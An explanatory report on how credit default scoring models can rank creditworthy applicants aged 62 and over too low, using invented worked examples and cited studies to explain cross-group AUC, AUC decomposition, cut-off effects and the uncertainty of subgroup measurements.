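# Age gaps in credit default scores: how creditworthy older applicants can be ranked too low and refused

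## Credit default scores and what the terms mean

A credit default model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders run one on each application and use the resulting number, called the score, to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. Some lenders express the score as a chance of default, others as a chance of repayment or as points on a scale. In this report, a higher score always means a higher estimated chance of repayment.

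Such a model can do well across all applicants but poorly for one age group. This report is about older applicants who would repay a loan but score lower than younger applicants who would also repay.

### From past loans to a decision

To build a credit default score, a lender starts with loans whose outcomes it already knows. In the United States, Regulation B, published by the consumer finance regulator CFPB, describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To qualify as statistically sound, the system must be based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must revalidate it from time to time.

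The definition of default also varies between studies. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses Give Me Some Credit, a public set of 150,000 consumer credit records, where a borrower defaults by falling 90 or more days behind within a two-year window. A borrower who fell 60 days behind and then caught up does not count as a defaulter. About 6.7% of the borrowers defaulted. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) used 1.3 million loans from the US platform LendingClub, counted borrowers as defaulters if the platform wrote off their loan as a loss, and excluded loans still running. Roughly 20% defaulted. Both rates are high for ordinary lending. Annual reports of listed lenders point to default rates of about 0.5% to 2%, according to Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation of an Asymmetric Adjusted Activation Function for Class Imbalance Credit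 Scoring*.

Any definition of default divides applicants into two classes. A *repayer* is an applicant who repays, or would repay if approved. A *defaulter* is one who defaults, or would default if approved. The lender learns which class an applicant belongs to only after granting the loan.

The model then needs features, the facts about an applicant that go into the calculation. In Give Me Some Credit these include income, the ratio of debt to income, the share of available card credit in use, the number of open accounts, past late payments and the borrower's age. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, describe logistic regression as still the field's standard method. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a total *t*, which it turns into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Fitting the model means finding the weights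 that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the known outcomes. Boosted decision trees and neural networks can also pick up curved relationships and combinations of features, and they often predict better, but their scores are harder to explain to a refused applicant.

To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a cut-off and approves everyone at or above it. The best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Surrogate Losses* treats a missed defaulter as four times as costly as a wrongly refused repayer. If an applicant has a probability *p* of repaying, approval has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − *p*) and refusal has an expected cost of *p*. Approval costs less when *p* is above 0.8, so a lender with these costs and accurate probabilities would set its cut-off at 80%. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that in practice the cut-off shifts with a lender's capacity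 to make loans, its appetite for risk and regulatory requirements, so the same person with the same score may be approved one year and refused the next.

The score can affect a loan's terms as well as whether it is approved. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, note that lenders also use predictions of default risk to set interest rates, and Li and colleagues note that a retail bank's score can determine the most a person may borrow. An applicant who would repay but whose score is too low can therefore be charged more interest or allowed to borrow less, even if the loan is approved.

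Both kinds of mistake harm applicants. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, write that an applicant who is refused but would have repaid loses a chance to improve their social and economic position. An applicant who is approved and then defaults ends up in debt and has a harder time getting credit later. A lender therefore cannot help a group simply by approving more of its members regardless of risk.

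### Ten applicants, twenty-four pairs

The standard measures of a scoring model are easiest to understand with a small example. The ten applicants below are invented, with scores out of 100, and the last column shows whether each one repaid a loan or defaulted, or would have if given one.

| Applicant | Age | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 93 | Repays |
| B | 41 | 88 | Repays |
| C | 67 | 81 | Repays |
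| D | 29 | 77 | Repays |
| E | 45 | 70 | Defaults |
| F | 71 | 64 | Repays |
| G | 66 | 55 | Repays |
| H | 38 | 49 | Defaults |
| I | 74 | 40 | Defaults |
| J | 63 | 28 | Defaults |

With a cut-off of 60, the lender approves A to F. The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers the lender approves, which here is five of six, or 83%. The *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters it approves, which here is one of four, or 25%.

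Both rates change with the cut-off. At 75 the lender approves only A to D, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the true positive rate to 4/6. At 50 it approves every repayer and still only one defaulter. A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the two rates at every cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the example, the curve climbs four steps of 1/6 as the cut-off falls past A, B, C and D. It moves right by 1/4 at E, climbs the last two steps at F and G, and then runs right along the top.

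The *AUC*, the area under this curve, summarises the ranking in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn repayer has a higher score than a randomly drawn defaulter, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. Six repayers and four defaulters form 24 pairs. A, B, C and D each outscore all four defaulters, which gives 16 correct pairs. F and G each score below E but above H, I and J, which adds six more. The total is 22 out of 24, an AUC of 0.92. Adding the areas of two strips under the curve, one 1/4 wide and 4/6 high and the other 3/4 wide and 1 high, also gives 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

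The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure of a credit model because defaulters are rare. In Give Me Some Credit, a lender who approved everybody would be right more than 93% of the time. *Surrogate Losses* reports a similar failure, in which a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, missed every defaulter until the researchers gave missed defaulters extra weight. The AUC does not reward a model for approving everybody, because it compares repayers with defaulters in pairs, however many there are of each. However, it gives every pair the same weight, including pairs of applicants whose scores are far from the cut-off, and it does not show which applicants are in the wrongly ranked pairs.

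### The trap in the word "positive"

In statistics, the "positive" class is usually the outcome one is trying to detect, whether or not it is welcome, as with a positive test for a disease. A lender is trying to detect default, so Li and colleagues call defaulters the positive samples, and many default models code default as 1 and repayment as 0. Other work reverses this. Kozodoi and colleagues and *The more the merrier* (2025) code repayment as 1, and Kallus and Zhou generally assign 1 to the outcome associated with a benefit for the individual, such as creditworthiness.

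"Positive" can mean repayer or defaulter, with the score giving the chance of that outcome. Either choice is fine, but readers can go wrong if they carry a conclusion from one to the other. For example, the meaning of "older positives get lower scores than younger positives" depends on the choice. If positive means repayer and the score is the chance of repaying, older repayers look riskier than they should compared with younger repayers, and some may lose a loan because of it. If positive means defaulter and the score is the chance of default, older defaulters look safer than younger defaulters. This is leniency towards older defaulters, not evidence that older repayers are at a disadvantage.

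The AUC gives no warning of the switch. Subtract every score in the example from 100, call the defaulters positive, and the count is still 22 pairs out of 24. The other rates do change their names. With the cut-off at 60, the example splits by age as follows:

| Share of applicants | Name if repayment is 1 | Name if default is 1 | Aged 62 and over | Under 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | True positive rate | True negative rate | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
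| Repayers refused | False negative rate | False positive rate | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Defaulters approved | False positive rate | False negative rate | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Defaulters refused | True negative rate | True positive rate | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The true positive rate depends on whether repayment or default is coded as 1. With repayment coded as 1, the rate is 67% for the older group and 100% for the younger one, which shows the older group's disadvantage. The only repayer the lender refused is G, who is 66. With default coded as 1, the rates are 100% and 50%, which could be misread as favouring older applicants when they mean that the lender refused both older defaulters and approved a younger one.

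*Equal opportunity* is a fairness criterion that requires the same true positive rate in every group, so its meaning depends on which outcome is coded as positive. This easily causes confusion, as a published example shows. Boddupalli codes default as 1 and applies the criterion to borrowers at different incomes. The model identified 73% of defaulters earning under $50,000 but only 56% of those earning over $100,000, and Boddupalli presents the gap of 16.86 percentage points as a recall deficit among high-income borrowers. But a defaulter the model misses looks safe enough for a lender to approve, so the gap means that high-income defaulters are more often treated as safe. These rates cover only defaulters, so they don't show how many repayers at each income the model would turn away.

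*Surrogate Losses* also codes default as 1 and measures equal opportunity among defaulters, so the 12.7-point gap it reports before any correction is the difference between age groups in the share of defaulters correctly flagged. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use the same coding but compare people who did not default, because they consider non-default the outcome relevant to opportunity. The three papers appeared within a few months of each other in 2026 but use "equal opportunity" for comparisons among different groups of people.

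From here on, "positive" means "repays", even when a study codes default as 1. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who are approved.

### Who counts as old

Regulation B, which forbids a scoring system from counting an older applicant's age against them, defines "elderly" as "age 62 or older." It counts age in completed years, so the definition applies from a person's 62nd birthday. This report uses "senior" with the same meaning, except where a study uses its own age band.

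Most research on age and credit scoring splits applicants at age 25. Kozodoi and colleagues did this in all seven of their datasets, Medina-Olivares and colleagues in all eight of theirs, and Kallus and Zhou in the German credit data, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applications. The split is usually meant to protect the young. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) calls applicants under 25 the vulnerable group and everyone else the "invulnerable" one. *Surrogate Losses* uses this cutoff because it follows a convention from a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders and because it matches the United Nations definition of youth as ages 15 to 24, a group that tends to have little credit history.

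This cutoff is poorly suited to questions about seniors. In the Give Me Some Credit data, it puts 98.6% of borrowers, about 148,000 people, in the older group, so a 26-year-old and a 76-year-old are counted together. A result for "older applicants" in such a study therefore covers nearly everyone, and the average can hide a gap that begins only at 62.

### The problem in brief

The model ranks the ten applicants well overall, with an AUC of 0.92, but dividing them at age 62 reveals a gap. Senior repayers have an average score of 67, against 86 for younger repayers, and in both misranked pairs, a senior who would repay scores below a 45-year-old who would default. At a cut-off of 60, the lender refuses one in three senior repayers and no younger ones. A lender that checks only the AUC will not notice this. Real models may not behave this way. Most public evidence shows that older people have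 higher average scores and that the young are at a disadvantage, so a lender has to test each model and product for a gap against seniors rather than assume one exists.

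## How a model can rank well overall and still misrank older applicants

The 24 pairs in the ten-applicant example fall into four kinds of six pairs each, depending on the ages of the repayer and the defaulter. Both misranked pairs have a senior repayer and a defaulter under 62, so the model ranks only four of the six pairs of that kind correctly. It correctly ranks every pair in which both applicants are in the same age group.

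### Splitting the AUC

Every pair of a repayer and a defaulter belongs to exactly one of these kinds, so the overall AUC is an average of four smaller AUCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs. Let *q* be the seniors' share of all repayers and *r* their share of all defaulters. If a lender draws one repayer and one defaulter at random, both are seniors with probability *q* × *r*, and the other weights follow in the same way:

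AUC = (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) × AUC(younger, younger) + (1 − *q*) × *r* × AUC(younger, senior) + *q* × (1 − *r*) × AUC(senior, younger) + *q* × *r* × AUC(senior, senior)

The repayer's age group comes first in each bracket and the defaulter's second. In the ten-applicant example, *q* and *r* are both one half, so each weight is a quarter. The AUC is therefore the average of 1, 1, 0.67 and 1, which is 0.92.

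Kallus and Zhou proved this formula in 2019 for any number of groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) derived it again for clusters of customers in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They called it the first formal decomposition of its kind to their knowledge, but the 2019 proof had already covered it.

The weights are products of shares, so a small group has little influence on the total. If seniors are 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, 81% of pairs contain no senior, 9% pair a senior repayer with a younger defaulter, and 1% pair two seniors. If seniors are 3% of each class, pairs of a senior repayer and a younger defaulter make up less than 3%.

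### A worked example

At a larger invented lender, scores in each of four groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 1.29 for younger repayers, 0 for younger defaulters, 0.36 for senior repayers and −0.83 for senior defaulters. Seniors are 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters.

The difference between two independent scores of this kind also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The chance that a repayer outscores a defaulter is therefore Φ(gap / 1.41), where the gap is the repayers' average minus the defaulters' average. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For a senior repayer and a younger defaulter, the gap is 0.36, so the chance is Φ(0.36 / 1.41) = Φ(0.25) = 0.60.

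| Repayer | Defaulter | Gap between averages | Chance the repayer scores higher | Share of all pairs | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 62 | Under 62 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.664 |
| Under 62 | Senior | 2.12 | 0.93 | 9% | 0.084 |
| Senior | Under 62 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 9% | 0.054 |
| Senior | Senior | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1% | 0.008 |
| All | All | | | 100% | 0.810 |

The overall AUC is 0.81, and the AUCs within the two age groups are 0.82 and 0.80. A reader who saw only these three numbers in a validation report would not notice a problem, because it shows up only when seniors are compared with younger people. A senior who would repay outscores a younger person who would default in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% under random ranking, while a younger person who would repay outscores a senior who would default in 93%.

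The misranking comes from a downward shift in older applicants' scores. Senior repayers score 0.93 below younger repayers on average, and senior defaulters score 0.83 below younger defaulters. These shifts are about the same size, so the gap between senior repayers and senior defaulters hardly changes, and the AUC within the senior group stays about the same. But the shift narrows the gap between senior repayers and younger defaulters, and widens the gap between younger repayers and senior defaulters. These two effects largely cancel out in the overall AUC, because the AUCs for the two comparisons, 0.60 and 0.93, average 0.77, which is not far below 0.81.

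Seniors make up the same share of repayers as of defaulters, so the two age groups repay at the same rate and risk does not explain the shift. Any rule that converted these scores into probabilities the same way for everyone would give seniors a lower average predicted chance of repaying than younger applicants, although the true rates are equal.

The overall AUC responds weakly to shifts in the senior scores. Adding 0.88 to every senior's score brings both cross-age AUCs to 0.81 but raises the overall AUC only from 0.810 to 0.817, a difference that a developer could easily put down to chance. Lowering the senior scores until every senior repayer falls below every younger defaulter still leaves the overall AUC at 0.76, only slightly worse than the 0.77 to 0.78 that Sudjianto and Liu report for three real models of credit card default.

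### Cross-group AUC and its variants

Kallus and Zhou call the chance that a repayer from one group outscores a defaulter from another the cross-group AUC, or xAUC. The disparity is one group's xAUC minus the other's. In the worked example it is 0.60 − 0.93 = −0.33 for seniors, and the negative value means they are at a disadvantage. Computing it only requires splitting the test data by age and outcome, then counting pairs as for an ordinary AUC.

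*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this measure as its standard for fairness between groups' scores, but defines the disparity as an absolute value. That suits an algorithm designed to reduce the disparity. But a lender that reports only the absolute value doesn't show which group is worse off, so an audit should give both cross-group AUCs.

A disparity can arise even when the model treats repayers of all ages identically. Suppose senior repayers had the same average score as younger ones, 1.29, while senior defaulters stayed at −0.83 and younger defaulters at 0. Senior repayers would outscore younger defaulters in 82% of pairs, and younger repayers would outscore senior defaulters in 93%, a gap of 11 points. The gap would arise entirely because the model identifies senior defaulters more accurately than younger ones.

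One way to avoid this problem is to compare both groups' repayers with the same defaulters. Kallus and Zhou define a variant that does this, the chance that a repayer from one group outscores a defaulter drawn from the whole population. In the altered example, this chance is the same for both age groups. In the original example, it is 0.62 for senior repayers and 0.83 for younger ones, so the repayers' own scores do differ there. The reverse measure compares all repayers with one group's defaulters, and is 0.92 for senior defaulters and 0.80 for younger ones. By this measure, too, the model scores seniors lower, because senior defaulters rank below repayers more often than younger defaulters do.

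Papers use the name "background negative, subgroup positive" AUC for two different measures. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which deals with software that detects abusive online comments, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues compare one group's positives with the negatives in the rest of the data, which makes the measure a cross-group AUC. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) and *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) compare the group's positives with all negatives, including the group's own. For the invented lender's seniors, the first definition gives 0.60 and the second 0.62. The difference would be larger if seniors made up a larger share of the defaulters.

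Vogel and colleagues also show that every fairness measure of this type is a weighted sum of five basic comparisons: defaulters with defaulters, repayers with repayers, and three differences between AUCs of repayers against defaulters. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) uses a simpler method, comparing each of the four AUCs with the overall one. In the worked example, the AUC within each age group is within about 0.01 of the overall AUC, but the AUC for senior repayers against younger defaulters is 0.21 below it.

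The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of age bands. Five bands give 25 AUCs, some of which may be based on very few people. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, suggest averaging each group's results over all the groups it is compared with when there is too little data to use every pair separately.

They also offer a version that treats age as continuous, so it needs no dividing line at 62. It separates the pairs in which the repayer is older than the defaulter from those in which the repayer is younger, and compares the share ranked correctly in each group. Among the ten applicants, the repayer is older in ten pairs, and the model ranks eight of them (80%) correctly. The repayer is younger in the other fourteen, and the model ranks 100% of those correctly. The drawback is that a pair aged 27 and 26 counts as much as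 a pair aged 75 and 30. In a portfolio with few seniors, most pairs would involve two younger people, so the average could hide a problem that begins in applicants' sixties.

### Comparing repayers with repayers

To check whether older applicants who would repay score lower than younger ones who would repay, a lender can compare scores in random pairs of one older and one younger repayer. None of the AUCs so far measures this directly. If the groups' scores didn't differ, the older repayer would score higher in half the pairs. In the worked example, the older repayer scores higher in just over 25% of pairs, since Φ(−0.93 / 1.41) is 0.255.

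Borkan and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called the positive average equality gap. It is one half minus the chance that a repayer from the rest of the population outscores one from the group in question, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. For the seniors in the example it is 0.5 − 0.745, or about −0.25. It also averages, over all cut-offs, the difference between the two groups' true positive rates (the share of repayers approved). The measure is zero if the rates are equal at every cut-off, but a zero guarantees equal rates only at some cut-off, which may not be the one the lender uses.

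The cross-group AUC is easy to confuse with a comparison of repayers with repayers. Sudjianto and Liu give a hypothetical credit model with three clusters, one of them "Seniors with irregular cash flows", and an AUC of 0.60 between seniors and young adults. By their definition, this figure is how often a senior positive (a creditworthy senior) outscores a young negative (a young adult who is not creditworthy). They write that it indicates that seniors often score below young adults who are positives, but it does not directly measure how two creditworthy people rank against each other.

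Either gap can exist without the other. The table below gives four versions of the invented lender. The younger group's scores are the same in all four, so the AUC among younger applicants is always 0.82.

| Seniors' scores | AUC among seniors | Senior repayer beats younger defaulter | Younger repayer beats senior defaulter | Senior repayer beats younger repayer | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
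| As in the worked example | 0.80 | 60% | 93% | 26% | 0.81 |
| All raised by 0.88 | 0.80 | 81% | 81% | 49% | 0.82 |
| Repayers average 1.29, defaulters −0.83 | 0.93 | 82% | 93% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Repayers and defaulters both average 0.645 | 0.50 | 68% | 68% | 32% | 0.79 |

The third version has a cross-group disparity, but repayers score equally across the age groups. In the last, the disparity is zero, yet senior repayers are ranked below younger ones in about two-thirds of pairs. Borkan and colleagues simulated another case, in which the model shifts a group's scores only slightly. Repayers and defaulters remain almost perfectly separated, with AUCs of 0.99 or more both within the group and across groups, but the equality gap reaches 0.42 in absolute value, close to its maximum.

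Even with such a small shift, a lender could approve every repayer of any age by placing the cut-off well. Borkan and colleagues say that this kind of shift *may* be a problem, whereas differences in the AUCs probably are one, because they show that the model has put people in the wrong order. But scores also affect loan terms, so a senior who clears the cut-off with a lower score than an equally safe younger applicant could pay more.

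Neither measure can show by itself that a lower score is a mistake. Two people may both repay although one had a 95% chance of doing so and the other 75%. If senior repayers really were riskier on average before the outcome was known, an accurate model would score them lower, creating a gap among repayers. The cross-group AUC could differ for the same reason. Kallus and Zhou caution that when groups repay at different rates, calling a disparity unfair assumes that randomly drawn members of each group *should* face similar risks of misranking. In the worked example, the equal repayment rates show that the seniors' scores are too low for their actual risk. With real applicants, a lender needs other evidence of this.

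### Why equal AUCs within groups are not enough

An AUC within one group depends only on the order of that group's members. If a lender took 50 points off every senior's score, or halved it, the order among seniors would stay the same, and so would their AUC. The cross-group AUCs and the comparison of repayers with repayers would change, because they depend on where seniors stand relative to everyone else. Two groups can therefore have equal within-group AUCs with a gap of almost any size between them. Kallus and Zhou rely on the same fact when they correct one group's scores without changing the order inside it.

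The comparison has a further weakness, which *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) explains using the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at a cut-off. A group's AUC equals one half plus the average of this difference over all the cut-offs that approve the top 10% of the group, the top 20%, and so on. Approving the top 20% of seniors requires a different cut-off from approving the top 20% of younger applicants, so the two AUCs average over different cut-offs, while the lender applies one cut-off to everybody.

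At the invented lender, a cut-off of 0.645 is halfway between the average scores of younger repayers and younger defaulters. The difference between the two rates at that cut-off is 0.48 for younger applicants but 0.32 for seniors, although the seniors' AUC is only 0.02 lower. The model separates seniors best at a score of about −0.24, far below the scores this lender approves. Baranovski proposes choosing one set of cut-offs, ideally the lender's own, and comparing the groups on those.

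### What Kallus and Zhou found in real data

Kallus and Zhou tested their measure on the German credit data. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The cross-group AUC was 0.708 for repayers under 25 and 0.802 for older repayers. The young were at a disadvantage in this test because a young repayer was less likely to outscore an older defaulter than an older repayer was to outscore a young defaulter.

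When repayers were compared with all defaulters, the cross-group AUC was 0.712 for young repayers and 0.791 for older ones. The model also ranked young applicants less well among themselves, with an AUC of 0.726 against 0.788 for older applicants, so a simple downward shift in scores cannot fully explain the gap. A second kind of model, which builds its ranking directly from pairs, gave similar cross-group AUCs of 0.714 and 0.788.

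This is weak evidence even about the young. The standard errors of the two cross-group AUCs were 0.048 and 0.031. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.094 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly have produced it. The result is no evidence about seniors, because everyone aged 25 or over is in one group.

The clearest case in the paper comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a US tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Equivant, defended it against charges of racial bias partly by pointing to similar AUCs for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data about 6,167 people, with not reoffending as the positive outcome. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which seems to favour the Black group. But the cross-group AUCs favoured white defendants. Black defendants who did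 not reoffend outscored white defendants who did in 60.4% of pairs, while white defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who did in 81.3%.

These numbers resemble the 60% and 93% in the worked example in that the disadvantaged group's repayers, or here non-reoffenders, are ranked little better than chance against the other group's defaulters, or here reoffenders. The important difference is that Kallus and Zhou found the COMPAS model well calibrated in both groups, meaning its predicted probabilities matched what happened. A large cross-group gap can therefore occur even when the probabilities are accurate, so a lender cannot conclude from the gap alone that the model underestimates anyone's chance of repaying.

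### Looking for weak spots by cluster

Instead of age bands, Sudjianto and Liu used diagnostic software to group customers into clusters with similar characteristics, and applied the decomposition to those clusters. Their main credit test used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Three boosted-tree models, restricted to very simple trees, reached AUCs of 0.774 to 0.780 on the test data. Within a few clusters, the AUC was near or below 0.6, meaning the models barely separated repayers from defaulters.

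The Taiwanese results show that a model can have an acceptable overall figure and still hardly work for some groups. A lender could use the method to find such groups and then check how many seniors are in them. The results cannot show whether older repayers score below younger defaulters, because the clusters are not age groups and the results concern ranking within clusters.

When there are many clusters, most pairs consist of cases from two different clusters. In a second test, on 200,000 synthetic card transactions, Sudjianto and Liu split a fraud model's AUC of 0.771 into 0.120 from pairs within clusters and 0.651 from pairs across clusters. An audit of only the pairs within clusters would have covered a small part of what the AUC measures.

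The Taiwanese models code default as the positive outcome. Coding repayment as positive instead leaves the AUC within each age group unchanged but swaps the two cross-group AUCs. The figure originally labelled "senior positives against young negatives" compares younger repayers with senior defaulters.

### Equalising one kind of pair

Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Minimax AUC Fairness* that a lender that closes a gap by equalizing one pair of AUCs can leave unfairness elsewhere. When the within-group AUCs are equal, the cross-group AUCs can still differ, as the worked example shows. A model with equal cross-group AUCs can also fail to rank applicants within one group. In the last row of the table above, the model gives senior repayers and senior defaulters the same average score, halfway between those of younger repayers and younger defaulters. Both cross-group AUCs are 68%, so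 the disparity is zero, but among seniors the score is no better than chance.

Yang and colleagues produced a similar failure with synthetic data. A model trained only to maximise the overall AUC could barely separate one group's positives from its negatives, although the other three AUCs were high.

Yang and colleagues argue that equality within each category is still insufficient. In their hypothetical hiring example, qualified women outrank unqualified women 80% of the time, and the same holds among men. Across the sexes, a qualified person outranks an unqualified one 60% of the time in both directions. Neither sex does worse than the other, but a qualified woman is more likely to be ranked below an unqualified man than below an unqualified woman. Four bell curves of equal width could not produce these figures, though less regular distributions might. They conclude that all four AUCs should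 ideally be equal, and train their model to raise whichever is lowest.

On real data, the case for checking all four AUCs is stronger than the evidence for any particular method of correcting the gaps. Yang and colleagues found cross-group gaps in all four of their datasets, including the Taiwanese default data divided by gender, and within-group gaps in two. One of those two was a bank marketing dataset divided by age, with people under 25 and over 60 in one group. On that dataset, the lowest of the four AUCs was 84% of the highest with a method that penalised only the cross-group gap, and 86% with their own method. The improvement is small, and the task was to predict who would open a term deposit rather than who would default. Because the young and the old were in one group, opposite effects on them could also cancel out.

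Even when two groups have equal AUCs, their scores can differ near the cutoff for approval. Vogel and colleagues give the example of a bank whose defaulters have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In one group, repayers' scores are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. In the other, most repayers score above 0.8 but some score very low. Repayers from both groups are equally likely to outscore a defaulter, so the AUCs match. But a bank that approves only high scores would accept very different shares of the two groups' repayers.

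Liu and colleagues try to deal with this by restricting the cross-group AUC to applicants in the top part of the ranking, such as the top 10%. This focuses on the scores that drive decisions, but it includes only repayers in that top part, which is a serious flaw for refused seniors. If a model ranks most senior repayers below the cutoff, only the highest-scoring few remain, and the measure can look good because it leaves out the seniors it was meant to protect.

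## From a low score to a refusal, and how far a measured gap can be trusted

A low score leads to a refusal only if it falls below the cut-off, so the harm to seniors depends on where the lender sets the cut-off. At the invented lender with bell-curve scores, younger repayers average 1.29, senior repayers 0.36, younger defaulters 0 and senior defaulters −0.83. The share of each group above a cut-off *c* is Φ(average − *c*). With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, the lender approves Φ(0.36 − 0.5), or 44%, of senior repayers. The gaps in the table come from unrounded shares.

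| Cut-off | Younger repayers approved | Senior repayers approved | Gap in points | Younger defaulters approved | Senior defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 99% | 91% | 8 | 84% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 44% | 34 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 (strict) | 24% | 5% | 19 | 2% | 0.2% |

The gap in refusal rates between senior and younger repayers peaks at 36 percentage points when the cut-off is about 0.83, halfway between the two groups' average scores. It narrows on either side because a very low cut-off approves nearly everyone and a very high one refuses nearly everyone. The lenient lender has a smaller gap than the strict one but a larger ratio. It refuses senior repayers about eight times as often as younger ones (9% against 1%), while the strict lender refuses them only about 1.2 times as often (95% against 76%). A lender should report both groups' rates, since a difference or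 a ratio alone can make the same scores look harmless.

Some of these refusals would happen even with accurate scores, because any lender turns away some people who would have repaid. Suppose 5% of applicants in each age group default. Among applicants who score exactly 0.5, the lender's cutoff, about 94% of the younger ones and 98% of the seniors repay. Seniors who score −0.39 also have a 94% chance of repaying. The lender refuses seniors who score between −0.39 and 0.5, though they are at least as likely to repay as the younger applicants it only just approves. This range contains 33% of all senior repayers. Another 23% score below −0.39, and the lender would still refuse them if it corrected the scores, a share similar to the 21% of younger repayers it refuses.

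### Equal AUCs and unequal refusals

In Vogel and colleagues' example of a bank whose AUCs match across two groups, the bank refuses 30% of repayers in one group and 60% in the other at a cut-off of 0.85.

This can happen because the AUC is an average. When both groups are compared with the same defaulters, it is the average share of repayers approved when the cut-off is set at each defaulter's score in turn. Equal averages guarantee only that the two ROC curves cross somewhere. In the example they cross at a cut-off of 0.72, where the bank refuses 20% of repayers in each group but also approves about 25% of defaulters, possibly more than it can afford. At low cut-offs, the group that did better at 0.85 does worse, because a few of its repayers have very low scores. Vogel and colleagues propose training the model to equalise chosen points on the curves instead of the AUCs.

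A *partial AUC* averages over only the part of the ROC curve that matters for decisions. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the range in which a selective lender would operate, approving at most 20% of defaulters.

At the invented lender, approving at most 20% of all defaulters requires a cut-off of about 0.79 or higher. Over that range, the average share of repayers approved is 48% for younger applicants and 18% for seniors. Over the whole curve, the figures were 83% and 62%, so the gap is wider on the partial measure, at 30 points rather than 21.

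This works only if repayers in both groups are compared with the same defaulters. If each group's repayers are compared only with defaulters of their own age, the 20% limit corresponds to a cut-off of 0.84 for younger applicants and 0.01 for seniors.

Liu and colleagues prefer to use a top share of the ranking because people find it easier to choose than a false positive rate. Their formula returns zero when a group has no repayers in the top part, so a zero may mean either that the model ranked everyone wrongly or that there was nobody to rank.

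Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, calculate a *localized AUC* for one person at a time. It uses every pair in the data but gives more weight to pairs in which both people resemble that person in age, sex, health and other features. "Localized" therefore refers to similar people, not to scores near the cut-off. The measure shows where a model ranks people poorly without splitting the data into small subgroups, and it has a standard error.

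They tested the method on PREVENT, a US model of cardiovascular risk. In survey data on 17,748 people, the ordinary AUC was 0.88 in the half where they predicted good performance and 0.78 in the other half. In the UK Biobank, a separate set of 355,122 people, the figures were 0.76 and 0.71. Age was the feature most strongly linked to performance, and the model did worse for older people.

The same approach could help a lender find older applicants whom its model ranks poorly against one another. But a 70-year-old's localized AUC gives the most weight to pairs in which both people resemble that applicant, so it mostly compares seniors with seniors and would hardly change if all their scores shifted down together. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low value need not mean the model is faulty, because people with nearly the same risk are hard to rank. In one of their simulations, the AUC was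 0.69 in one half of the data and 0.88 in the other, even though the same process generated both halves.

### Sixty senior defaulters

Suppose the invented lender tests its model on 12,000 applicants, of whom 5% default. Seniors are 10% of both repayers and defaulters, so the sample has 10,260 younger repayers, 1,140 senior repayers, 540 younger defaulters and only 60 senior defaulters. Comparing younger repayers with senior defaulters gives 615,600 pairs, but each senior defaulter appears in 10,260 of them, so a single one with an unusually high score can put thousands of pairs in the wrong order.

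The variance of an AUC takes this into account. Let *A* be the AUC, *m* the number of repayers and *n* the number of defaulters. *Q*₁ is the chance that one repayer outscores two randomly drawn defaulters, and *Q*₂ is the chance that two randomly drawn repayers both outscore the same defaulter. For large samples,

variance of the AUC ≈ (*Q*₁ − *A*²) / *m* + (*Q*₂ − *A*²) / *n*

For younger repayers against senior defaulters, *A* is 0.933, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are both 0.8845. The variance is 0.0139/10,260 + 0.0139/60, or about 0.00023, and nearly all of it comes from the 60 defaulters. The standard error is the square root, 0.015, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.90 to 0.96. The AUC among seniors is less certain, at 0.80 with a standard error of 0.029 and a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.86.

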